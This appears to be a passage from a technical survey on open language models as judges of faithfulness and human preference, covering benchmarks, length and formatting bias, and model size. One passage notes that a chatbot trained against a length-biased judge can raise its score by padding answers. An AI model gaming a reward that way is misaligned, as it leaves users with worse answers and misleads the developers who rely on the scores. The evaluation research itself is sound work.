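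Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) also found in *PARALLAX* that a simple measure of word overlap almost perfectly separated true from invented answers in this part of HaluEval. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the difference in length, because the measure compares each answer with the correct one, which a judge would not normally see.

Length is probably less useful for the dialogue part, because swapping one name for another barely changes it. The best evidence there comes from *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026). They trained DeBERTa-v3, a small model, on 21,000 HaluEval items with the source included, then tested it with and without the source. The table shows F1 with "unfaithful" as the positive class. Calling everything unfaithful would score 0.67.

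| Part of HaluEval | With the source | Without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Chundru and Biswas conclude that the model compares text with its source. Their results for summaries are convincing, because the score fell almost to the level of the trivial rule. In dialogue, however, the model could evidently judge most replies without the source. It may have recognised ChatGPT's style or known that Spielberg did not direct *The Dark Knight*. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but neither involves checking whether a reply is faithful to its source.

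HalluJudge's results also suggest that it relied on a shortcut. It beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points on HalluDial's invented replies but was about 10 points worse on natural replies. It had most likely learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes when inventing things, even though Luo and colleagues had told GPT-4 to match the tone and length of the faithful reply. Natural errors may be subtler and their labels are less reliable, which would lower any judge's score but would not explain why a 7B model did so much better than GPT-4o on the invented replies.

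Judging faithfulness is much harder without stylistic clues. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) generated unfaithful text that closely matched the style of the faithful text. Models prompted with a few examples judged it only slightly better than chance.

A team can look for shortcuts in its own test by running the judge without the source, as Chundru and Biswas did. It can also edit the source and leave the reply unchanged. If the brochure were changed to say that Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania, the chatbot's reply would become faithful, but a judge that relied on the reply's style would still reject it.

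### Small trained checkers and general models

More recent tests of open judges mostly use summaries and answers to questions, which only partly resemble dialogue. Summaries contain few greetings or opinions and rarely depend on anything a user said earlier, but they are often longer than a chatbot's reply and draw on longer sources.

These tests often include small models trained only to detect unsupported claims. The best known is MiniCheck, which was trained partly on errors that GPT-4 wrote for that purpose. Its developers also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled pairs of a document and a claim. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared MiniCheck and similar checkers with general models on four sets of human-labelled summaries. Three of the sets come from datasets that are also part of LLM-AggreFact.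 The table shows average balanced accuracy. For general models, the whole-summary figure comes from the better of two prompts.

| Judge | Parameters | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (trained checker) | 110 million | 66% | 67% |
| MiniCheck RoBERTa (trained checker) | 355 million | 62% | 69% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (trained checker) | 7 billion | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 66% | 65% |
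| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 59% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 74% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | Undisclosed | 77% | 73% |

The trained checker clearly outperformed general models of the same size, 7 to 8 billion parameters, and roughly matched open models ten times larger. The prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 67% with one whole-summary prompt and 75% with the other.

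Checking a reply claim by claim, rather than as a whole, helped Llama 3.1 8B and the smallest MiniCheck but slightly hurt the strongest judges. The losses may be due to false alarms adding up across claims. The gains may be hard to reproduce with a small model alone, because Llama 3.3 70B split all the replies into claims. For the general models, the prompt also differed between the two methods.

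MiniCheck looks even stronger in *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which presents ContextualJudgeBench. In this test, judges pick the better of two texts based on the same source. In 250 pairs of answers and 250 pairs of summaries, one text is more faithful to the source than the other. Each pair is shown in both orders, and a judge gets credit only if it picks the more faithful text both times, so random guessing scores 25%.

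| Judge | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 48% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 83% | 70% |
| o1 (closed) | 84% | 59% |

The comparison favours MiniCheck, which scores each text separately and picks the one with the higher score. The order of the texts therefore cannot affect its result, and guessing would give it 50%. A general model has to be right in both orders, so one that is right 80% of the time in each order could score as low as 60%. MiniCheck is still a strong checker, but its lead over the general models is smaller than it appears in the table.

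In the same test, when the source did not contain the answer to a question, the correct choice was a reply that declined to answer. MiniCheck chose that reply in only 20% of these pairs and preferred the invented answer in the rest. A refusal makes no claim for the source to support, so a checker trained on claims may give it a low score. A reply such as "The brochure doesn't say which country it's in" is still faithful, so a team using such a checker for dialogue should handle refusals separately.

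Trained checkers can also fail on unfamiliar subjects. When Chundru and Biswas tested their HaluEval-trained model on claims about biomedical research, it labelled nearly all of them unfaithful and ranked them no better than chance. A model trained on medical papers and 484 labelled examples was right 76% of the time, compared with about 65% for always choosing the more common label. That test had only 106 items, so the margin of error is about 8 points. MiniCheck had much broader training, but it also lost ground to general models when Seo and colleagues corrected their test's labels.

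For dialogue, it would be sensible to have a general model remove greetings, resolve pronouns and list the claims, then have MiniCheck compare each claim with the source and the earlier turns. None of these experiments tested this combination on conversations, so it would need to be tested on its own labelled sample.

### Showing the judge labelled examples from the same source

Every judge in Tamber and colleagues' comparison did badly on FaithBench, a benchmark built from articles on which existing checkers disagreed. No general open model had a balanced accuracy above 67% with whole-summary prompts. The researchers then tried FaithJudge, a method that gives the model nine other summaries of the same article, in which people have marked and explained the unfaithful passages, before it judges a summary.

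This raised Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy from 67% at best to 77%, and GPT-4o's from 66% to 79%. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 72%, up from at most 58% with other prompts. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 61%. The examples probably help because different models tend to make the same mistakes about the same article.

The drawback is that people have to label several texts for each source. That is reasonable for a team that tests every new version of its chatbot on the same few hundred conversations, because it can reuse the labels. It would not work for live conversations, where most questions and sources are new.

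A mid-sized model can also do fairly well without such examples. In *OPENLGAUGE*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) had open models mark the errors in a summary before grading its factual consistency. Across two sets of news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.63 for Gemma 2 27B and 0.66 for a 70B version of Llama 3.1. GPT-4, which graded the summaries with a different prompt, reached 0.64. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.24, although it may also have had a different prompt.

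### When the judge knows better than the source

A faithfulness judge should ignore its own knowledge, but it might not do so completely. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sentences that models wrote from short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Some lists were true, some had names or dates swapped at random, and some were about invented people and places. The researchers graded the faithfulness of 648 of these texts from 1 to 5 and compared their grades with those of several judges.

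Kimi K3's grades were higher than the researchers' by an average of 0.35 points when the facts were true and 0.16 points when they had been altered, so it seems to have given some extra credit for truth. The effect is small, but Kimi K3 is far larger than a mid-sized model and was among the better judges in the study. A smaller judge might be worse at separating faithfulness from truth.

The researchers refined the judging prompt on 540 texts using DeepSeek V4 Pro, another very large model, and fitted it too closely to that sample. DeepSeek's weighted kappa with the researchers' grades was 0.56 on those texts but 0.35 on 108 new ones. With the same prompt, Kimi K3 had a kappa of 0.71 on both sets.

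Most dialogue tests take their sources from Wikipedia or similar collections of facts, so the claims that are true are usually also the ones the source supports. A team can test whether a judge checks for support rather than truth by adding a few sources with deliberate errors and confirming that the judge rejects replies that correct the errors.

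## Judging which answer people prefer

A preference judge receives a question and two answers and predicts which answer people would choose. It has no fact or source to check the answers against. Several popular tests use this format, but only some of their labels record people's actual choices.

### Who decides which answer is better

MT-Bench gets its labels from recruited annotators. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories, including roleplay, coding and mathematics, and asked each annotator to judge answers to at least 20 of them. When an annotator's vote differed from GPT-4's, they showed the annotator GPT-4's explanation. Annotators called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

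On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, the labels are visitors' votes on answers to their own questions. Voters know what they wanted from the answer, which an annotator has to guess. But usually only one person votes on each pair of answers, so the data don't show whether a second person would have agreed.

*RewardBench* (2024) is a set of prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. It was designed for reward models, which score answers to help train chatbots, but testers also use it for judges. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), RewardBench's 2,985 prompts include hand-checked pairs from MT-Bench and a similar test, working and faulty versions of code, and requests that a chatbot should or should not refuse. That paper also found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when developers used them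 for training.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by setting one chosen answer against three rejected ones for most prompts, so that guessing scores 25%. They avoided preference votes, which they considered too subjective, and looked for answers that were right or wrong. For one part, for example, they created rejected answers by having a model answer a slightly altered prompt, so that its answer missed the point of the original.

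Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) went furthest in this direction with *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each, checked the answers against an answer key or by running the code, and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers in each pair, their style gives little indication of which is right.

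### Why JudgeBench does not measure preference

Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should first check whether each answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if the answers are equal on both. On a hard physics problem, crowdworkers may instead pick the longer or more plausible answer. JudgeBench is therefore not based on which answer people would choose.

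In the Kilimanjaro example, a test built from votes would label the cheerful answer as better, while a test built like JudgeBench would label the accurate one as better, so no judge could get that pair right in both tests.

Tan and colleagues used the same judging prompt for both kinds of test. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and counted a verdict as wrong if it reversed when the order changed.

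| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 79.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 79.5% | 64.3% |

The three strongest judges are almost tied on MT-Bench but 12 points apart on JudgeBench. Llama 3.1 70B predicts people's votes about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but is worse at spotting errors, so someone choosing a judge by its MT-Bench score would miss the difference.

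A judge that guessed in both answer orders would score only 25% on JudgeBench, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe scores near 50% as close to guessing.

### Why the best possible score is below 100%

If 70% of people prefer answer A and the test uses one person's vote as its label, that label will be "A" 70% of the time. Even a judge that knows exactly what people prefer can do no better than choose A, which will be marked wrong 30% of the time.

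Agreement between people gives a rough idea of where this ceiling lies. On a pair where a share p of people prefer A, two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best judge agrees with a random person with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If two people agree on an average share h of all pairs, then

h ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2.

The ceiling on a judge's agreement with people is lowest when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest when every pair divides them in the same proportion. Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed on 81% of MT-Bench pairs, excluding ties, which puts the ceiling between 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% was therefore close to the best possible score, and the judges in the table above may be bunched just below 80% because they too are near their ceiling. A judge can agree with people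 more often than they agree with each other without having better taste than they do.

Even strong judges agree with people less often when the answers are closer in quality. MT-Bench compared chatbots of very different quality, from the original LLaMA 13B to GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of pairs when the two chatbots were evenly matched, and on nearly all pairs when one was far better.

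*JudgeArena*, which uses more recent Arena votes on stronger chatbots, reports much less agreement. When the researchers relabelled 200 comparisons, their kappa was 0.2. With two equally common labels and no ties, that means 60% agreement, and the formula would put the ceiling between 60% and 72%. This estimate is rough because 200 items leave a wide margin of error and the researchers' tastes may differ from those of Arena's users.

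Collecting more votes on each pair raises the maximum agreement a judge can reach with the labels. If 70% of people prefer A, a judge that picks A will match the label on 70% of such pairs when one person votes on each, and on 84% when the label is the majority of five votes.

### How well current open judges do

*JudgeArena* tested judges on English Arena votes, with 100 prompts for each of 20 popular chatbots. Each judge gave both answers a score from 0 to 10, and the software converted the difference into a probability:

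P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s_B − s_A))).

Scores of 6 and 8, for example, give the second answer a 65% chance of winning. The table shows how well the resulting verdicts matched the votes.

| Judge | Kappa with Arena votes | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 | $0.25 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.15 | $4.16 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.14 | $4.07 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.12 | $0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash (closed) | 0.17 | $0.47 |
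| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 0.11 | $0.36 |

The researchers used Gemma 4 31B as the judge in their own chatbot comparisons. It tied for the highest kappa, cost the least, and beat Qwen3.5 27B in most of the non-English languages they tested. Its lead in English is small, given that each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.03. None of the judges reached the researchers' own kappa of 0.2, although the paper describes them as outperforming it.

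A kappa of 0.17 seems poor, though much of the shortfall may come from the votes rather than the judge. This level of agreement is still enough to rank chatbots roughly. Arena gives each chatbot an Elo rating, a score based on its wins and losses. The ratings that *JudgeArena* calculated from Gemma's verdicts were off by 54 points on average, enough to turn an even match into a predicted win rate of 58%. An error of that size would matter little when comparing a strong chatbot with a weak one, but it could easily reverse the order of two similar ones.

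*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report for a family of open models, gives recent results for open judges on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. It compares three Qwen models to find a judge for labeling training data. The RewardBench 2 results appear below, with the source of each part's labels. Qwen3.5 35B uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, and Qwen3 235B is much larger than a mid-sized model.

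| Part of RewardBench 2 | Prompts | Source of the labels | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models that agree | 77.9 | 68.0 | 80.4 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program that checks the answer | 45.6 | 41.2 | 43.1 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote of models, then people | 75.4 | 71.0 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with a rubric, then people | 91.8 | 91.6 | 94.7 |
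| Focus | 495 | Rejected answers made to miss the point | 81.4 | 77.0 | 87.5 |
| Ties | 102 | People | 87.1 | 44.0 | 76.0 |
| Average | | | 76.5 | 65.5 | 76.1 |

All three judges did badly at judging answers to precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". A short script can check many such rules perfectly, so there is no reason to use a judge for those.

The "Ties" part contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge scores well if it rates every correct answer above every wrong one and does not strongly favour one correct answer over another. About two thirds of the gap between the averages of Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3.5 35B comes from the Ties score. Ties has only 102 prompts but counts as much towards the average as each of the other parts, so the separate scores are more useful than the average to someone who never expects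 to compare equally good answers.

Trained reward models can score higher. In 2025, Malik and colleagues reported a score of 84.1 for Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, ahead of the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. But Land and Bikel found that the Skywork model agreed with labels they had flagged as wrong, so its lead may partly reflect quirks in the tests.

On JudgeBench, Qwen3.6 27B averaged 84.0% across the four subjects, or about 82% when weighted by the number of pairs, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 70B in Tan and colleagues' experiment. The prompts differed, and the treatment of reversed verdicts may have too, but those differences probably don't explain the whole 30-point gap. Open judges have become much better at finding the correct answer, but their scores on human preference votes cannot rise nearly as far.

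### Length and formatting

Fradkin and colleagues found that people tend to vote for longer answers. Judges often prefer them too. Zheng and colleagues tested judges for this by adding a reworded copy of the list to 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

Soumik (2026), in a study that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with the one by Thakur and colleagues, measured the effect in five newer judges. The only open one was Llama 3.3 70B. Each of 50 pairs contained a short answer and a version padded with filler, so an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. Soumik defined bias as

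b = share of verdicts for the longer answer − share for the shorter one,

which runs from −1 to 1. Llama scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. With 50 pairs the margin of error is about 0.25, so Llama clearly favoured length, but Claude's apparent taste for brevity could be chance.

To check whether judges could recognise when length is useful, Soumik cut 25 good answers to about 40% of their original length. Llama picked the complete answer in 88% of these pairs, and each of the other judges did so in at least 96%. A judge that ignored length entirely would miss some answers that are better because they contain more.

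Formatting had an even larger effect on most of the judges. Soumik presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The preference also depended on the subject. Llama's was 0.70 on factual questions and 0.10 on creative writing, although each figure comes from only 20 verdicts.

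Soumik and a volunteer then judged 30 of these pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Llama chose markdown 73% of the time and prose 3%, and declared a tie on the rest. Soumik concludes that a judge is biased if it chooses markdown much more often than people do.

Choosing a judge for its agreement with human votes can favour one that turns a slight human preference into an overwhelming one. Suppose that, for every answer, 57% of readers prefer the version with markdown. A judge that always picks markdown will agree with 57% of votes, the highest agreement possible, while a judge that picks markdown at random 57% of the time will agree with only 51%. But with the first judge, the markdown chatbot wins every comparison, when it wins only 57% of the human votes.

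Expressing verdicts as probabilities reduces this problem, because the judge can show that a preference is slight. *JudgeArena* found that its ratings were closer to the human ratings when it used the probabilities instead of counting each verdict as a full win.

### Do debiasing methods help?

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including showing the answers in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differed, adding a five-part rubric, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and combining all three. Other methods included taking a majority vote of several verdicts and supplying a reference answer. The judges evaluated 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table shows the main results for Llama 3.3 70B.

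| Method | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on LLMBar | Ties declared on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 65.0% | 66.5% | 14 |
| Both orders | 68.0% | 60.0% | 67 |
| Rubric | 67.2% | 58.5% | 30 |
| Reasoning | 66.0% | 70.5% | 16 |
| All three combined | 69.5% | 53.5% | 80 |

The combined method was the best of these on MT-Bench and the worst on LLMBar, and ties probably explain much of the difference. People labelled 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs as ties, but Llama with a plain prompt declared only 14, so a method that declared more ties could match more of the human labels. In every LLMBar pair one answer is better, so declaring a tie is always a mistake.

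The combined method does not seem to have reduced Llama's bias. Its preference for padded answers rose from 0.44 to 0.56, and its preference for markdown fell only from 0.40 to 0.35. Higher agreement with people is not evidence that a judge has stopped responding to length.

The 4.5-point gain on MT-Bench is also uncertain. It was no longer significant after Soumik corrected for making 20 comparisons, though the 13-point loss on LLMBar still was. The closed models Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 11.5 and 7.5 points on MT-Bench with the same method. Asking for reasoning was the safest choice for Llama, since it raised agreement slightly on both tests.

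Counting reversed verdicts as ties makes sense only if a team's labels include ties. If every pair has a winner, the team could add the judge's scores from both orders and choose the answer with the higher total.

### Agreeing about the answers but not the winner

Two people can read a pair of answers the same way and still choose differently because they want different things. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also explains why judges disagree. They had 21 judges choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs from 17 datasets. The judges also compared the answers, shown in both orders, on 87 attributes such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy.

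When two judges chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons, and they still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. These averages leave out two very small models that strongly favoured one position.

A small study with people found the same pattern. On 21 pairs of answers that had divided the judges, seven people agreed on 58% of overall choices but 93% of attribute comparisons. One pair answered a question about which type of stand mixer to buy. All seven found the first answer more concise and the second more vivid. But three preferred the first, three preferred the second and one did not choose, so no judge could have matched more than three of the six votes.

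In another pair, an Arena user asked, "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" One answer treated the question as a joke, and the other explained that the sum is 2. The user voted for the explanation, but of the seven people who later read the answers, four preferred the joke, one preferred the explanation and two did not choose. A judge that agreed with most of them would be marked wrong.

The 85.9% agreement between judges is less impressive than it looks, because Cao and colleagues counted an attribute comparison only if both judges gave a clear verdict that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. When the judges had chosen different winners, only 22% of comparisons passed that test. With a single reading in one order, agreement was 69.5%. Agreement was also lowest on some of the attributes that matter most, at 64% for factual accuracy and 66% for whether the final answer was correct,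 and at least one judge must be wrong when two disagree about a fact.

Differences in priorities still explain part of the disagreement, and they can be changed. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each one:

P(A wins) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Each d is 1 if A has more of the attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no stable answer. Each w is a learned weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0% across the 21 judges. The gain was 4 points without RM-Bench, where style differences between the answers make the labels easy to predict.

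The best weights depended on whose preferences the labels recorded. Wordier answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so a judge tuned on one group's labels could do worse on another's.

The full method needs 174 extra verdicts per pair, one for each of the 87 attributes in each order. A simpler version listed each dataset's six most important attributes in the judging prompt. This raised Qwen3.5 27B from 70.8% to 73.3%, compared with 74.3% using all 87 weights. Choosing the six attributes took thousands of labelled pairs, but a team may be able to make a reasonable list by asking its annotators to explain their choices.

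Without adjustment, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B each matched 71.6% of the labels on the new pairs. Some of those labels came from people and others from answer keys or other models, so this figure doesn't measure agreement with human preference alone.

### Should a judge share people's taste for style?

Copying people's taste makes sense if the aim is to predict what they will choose. Users who like bullet points will keep choosing answers that contain them, so a judge that ignores formatting will predict their choices less accurately. Soumik found the strongest preference for markdown on technical and factual questions, where headings and lists may make an answer easier to use. A developer who removes that preference from the judge replaces the users' taste with their own.

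The case for correcting a judge's bias toward length or style is strongest when developers use its verdicts to improve a chatbot. If the judge rewards length, the easiest way to raise the chatbot's score is to make its answers longer, whether or not they become more useful. People can also mistake style for substance, as crowdworkers did when they missed errors in assertive text. Tan and colleagues would let style decide only between equally correct answers.

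Some widely used tests correct for style after the judge has given its verdicts. AlpacaEval estimates how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's, and the second version of Arena-Hard adjusts for both length and markdown. But length and quality often go together, so if a chatbot writes longer answers because it explains more, the adjustment can remove credit it deserves.

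It is usually better to judge factuality and preference separately. A team can first reject answers that are false or unfaithful, then use a preference judge to choose among the rest according to users' tastes. Reporting the win rate with and without a length adjustment shows how much of a chatbot's lead depends on longer answers. If the lead disappears after the adjustment, reading a sample of the longer answers can show whether the extra text is useful.

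## Choosing a model by size, reasoning and special training

Within a family of models, larger judges are usually more accurate, but most of the gain comes below about 30 billion parameters. Letting a small judge reason before giving its verdict can help as much as replacing it with a model several times larger. The results of training a model specifically to judge are less predictable, because the benefit often disappears on tasks unlike the training data.

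### Thirty-seven models on eight tasks

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 30 open and seven closed general models on 534 items. The largest open model had 70 billion parameters. In six of the eight tasks, with 416 items, the models judged whether text was undesirable, for example because it encouraged violence or revealed personal information. In another, they judged whether the two statements in each of 50 pairs meant the same thing. Only the remaining task, with 68 items, concerned truth, and in it the models compared answers to TruthfulQA questions with a reference. One person labelled all the items.

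The researchers removed models in stages. They first checked whether each model could return its verdict as JSON on 15 items, and dropped any model with two or more unreadable replies because it fell below the required 90%. The remaining models judged about 30 items per task with each of five prompts. Those with up to 9 billion parameters had to average an F1 of at least 0.85, while larger and closed models needed more than 0.9. The researchers also dropped Phi-4 14B and two DeepSeek-R1 models because they were slow without being more accurate, and OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters prevented them from processing some of the harmful text.

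| Models | At the start | Readable JSON | Accurate and practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, up to 8 billion parameters | 18 | 11 | 1 |
| Open, 9 to 32 billion | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Open, above 32 billion | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Closed | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Qwen2.5 7B was the only small model not eliminated. On the full set of items, the closed GPT-4o had the highest F1, at 0.96. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that Qwen2.5 14B and open models with at least 32 billion parameters also agree closely with the human labels. Of these, the 14B model is the most useful for a team with limited hardware.

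The evidence for a threshold at 32 billion parameters is thin, since only three open models at least that large reached the final stage: Qwen2.5 32B, QwQ 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The main cut used about 240 items, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points for a judge that is right 90% of the time, so some models probably passed or failed by luck. Gemma 2 9B passed and Gemma 2 27B did not, but the larger model faced a higher cut-off. Results on single tasks are even less certain. The task on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, has 34 items and a margin of about 10 points.

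The scores may also overstate how well some judges perform, because they appear to leave out unreadable replies. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful text. On the jailbreak items, models of up to 32 billion parameters often returned 15% to 26% unreadable replies with the longest of the final prompts.

That prompt contained detailed rules and worked examples. It gave the best results for models of at least 32 billion parameters and for Qwen2.5 14B, while most smaller models did better with the rules alone or a short instruction. Asking for the verdict before the explanation lowered scores slightly, especially for small models. Asking the judge to write its own answer first worked less well than giving it rules or examples.

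Biskupski and Kleber then gave six of the judges their own verdicts and prompted them to correct any mistakes. Nearly every combination of model and prompt performed worse. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B declined the most, while GPT-4o's average F1 fell by only 0.01. A second pass also takes more compute than the first, because the judge has to process its earlier reply as well, so there is little reason to use one.

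### The same models on a different task

Han and colleagues got a different ranking when they tested 54 judges, 43 of them open, on comparing answers with a reference. The open judges whose agreement with people was closest to the average agreement between people had 30 to 72 billion parameters. But a judge scores worse on this measure if it agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. The top judges by kappa with the annotators were Mixtral 8x22B at 0.813, Gemma 3 27B at 0.812 and Llama 3 70B at 0.811. Mixtral may have had an advantage, since it wrote some of the answers.

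GPT-4o, the best judge in Biskupski and Kleber's study, had a kappa of only 0.73, the same as Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5 7B, the only small model they didn't rule out, had a kappa of 0.53, and only two of the 54 judges scored lower. Deciding whether text is harmful is a different task from grading an answer as wrong, partly right or right, and a model that did well on one did not necessarily do well on the other.

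Models from different developers differ in training as well as size, so comparisons within a family show the effect of size more clearly. The table shows kappas from Han and colleagues for several families.

| Family | Kappa at each size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.53; 32B: 0.75; 72B: 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.73; 70B: 0.80; 405B: 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.56; 12B: 0.69; 27B: 0.81 |
| gpt-oss | 20B: 0.77; 120B: 0.76 |

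Each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.02, so there was no measurable gain from increasing Llama 3.1 from 70 to 405 billion parameters or gpt-oss from 20 to 120 billion. Going from a small model to a mid-sized one helped in every family that included both.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controls for training more strictly by using the same method to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Their accuracy rises steadily with size on four tests, including RewardBench and JudgeBench. Stability improves less predictably with size. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B was not consistently less sensitive to rewording than Qwen3 8B.

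Some jobs are easy enough for a very small judge. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters rescored 9,045 answers that gpt-oss 120B had already graded. Their scores differed by about 0.02 on average on a 0-to-1 scale. This measures only agreement between judges.

### Total and active parameters

The number in a model's name can refer to its total parameters or to those active at a time. A dense model uses all its parameters for every word it reads or writes. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a component called a router sends each word, or part of a word, to only a few of these blocks. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, has about 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time.

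A mixture-of-experts judge saves more time than memory. Its memory use depends on total parameters, because every expert must be loaded. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Gemma 4 26B-A4B needs about 50 gigabytes and the dense Gemma 4 31B about 60. The calculation for each word depends on active parameters, and the 26B model does roughly an eighth as much as the 31B.

Studies measure model size differently. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) groups Mixtral models by active parameters, whereas Cao and colleagues count total parameters. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active, so it could count as small by the first measure and fairly large by the second.

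Cao and colleagues' judges included seven sizes of Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 4 models, which the table compares on 11,765 pairs of answers.

| Judge | Total parameters | Active parameters | Matched labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 billion | All | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | All | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 billion | All | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | All | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | All | 70.8% |
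| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | 10 billion | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 69.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion | 4 billion | 69.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | All | 71.6% |

Accuracy rose with each step up to 27 billion parameters, but the much larger mixture-of-experts models did slightly worse than the dense 27B model. The comparison may favour Qwen3.5 27B, because Cao and colleagues used that model to screen the pairs. Even so, there seems to be little reason to run the 397B model for this job. Even Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored only 72.7%, although disagreement among the people who supplied some of the labels limits how high any judge can score.

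Gemma 4 shows a similar pattern on a task closer to faithfulness. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) had five Gemma 4 models decide, with reasoning turned off, whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 61% at 5 billion parameters, 64% at 8 billion, 70% at 12 billion and 75% at 31 billion. The mixture-of-experts model has 26 billion parameters but scored only 69%. Many of the items were ambiguous. On the few where at least 90% of annotators agreed, the 31B model made no mistakes, the 12B and 26B models were right 96% of the time, and the 5B model was right 81% of the time.

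A newer model can be a better judge than a larger, older one. In *Apertus 1.5*, Qwen3.6 27B beat the older Qwen3 235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, by 6.5 percentage points on JudgeBench. The newer model also fit on one server instead of the four that the older model required.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many recent open models can either reply at once or write out a long chain of reasoning first, so testers can compare the two modes in the same model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares them in three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares them in Qwen3.5 4B on three other tests. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter models.

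| Test | Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | Qwen3 4B | 95.1% | 96.1% |
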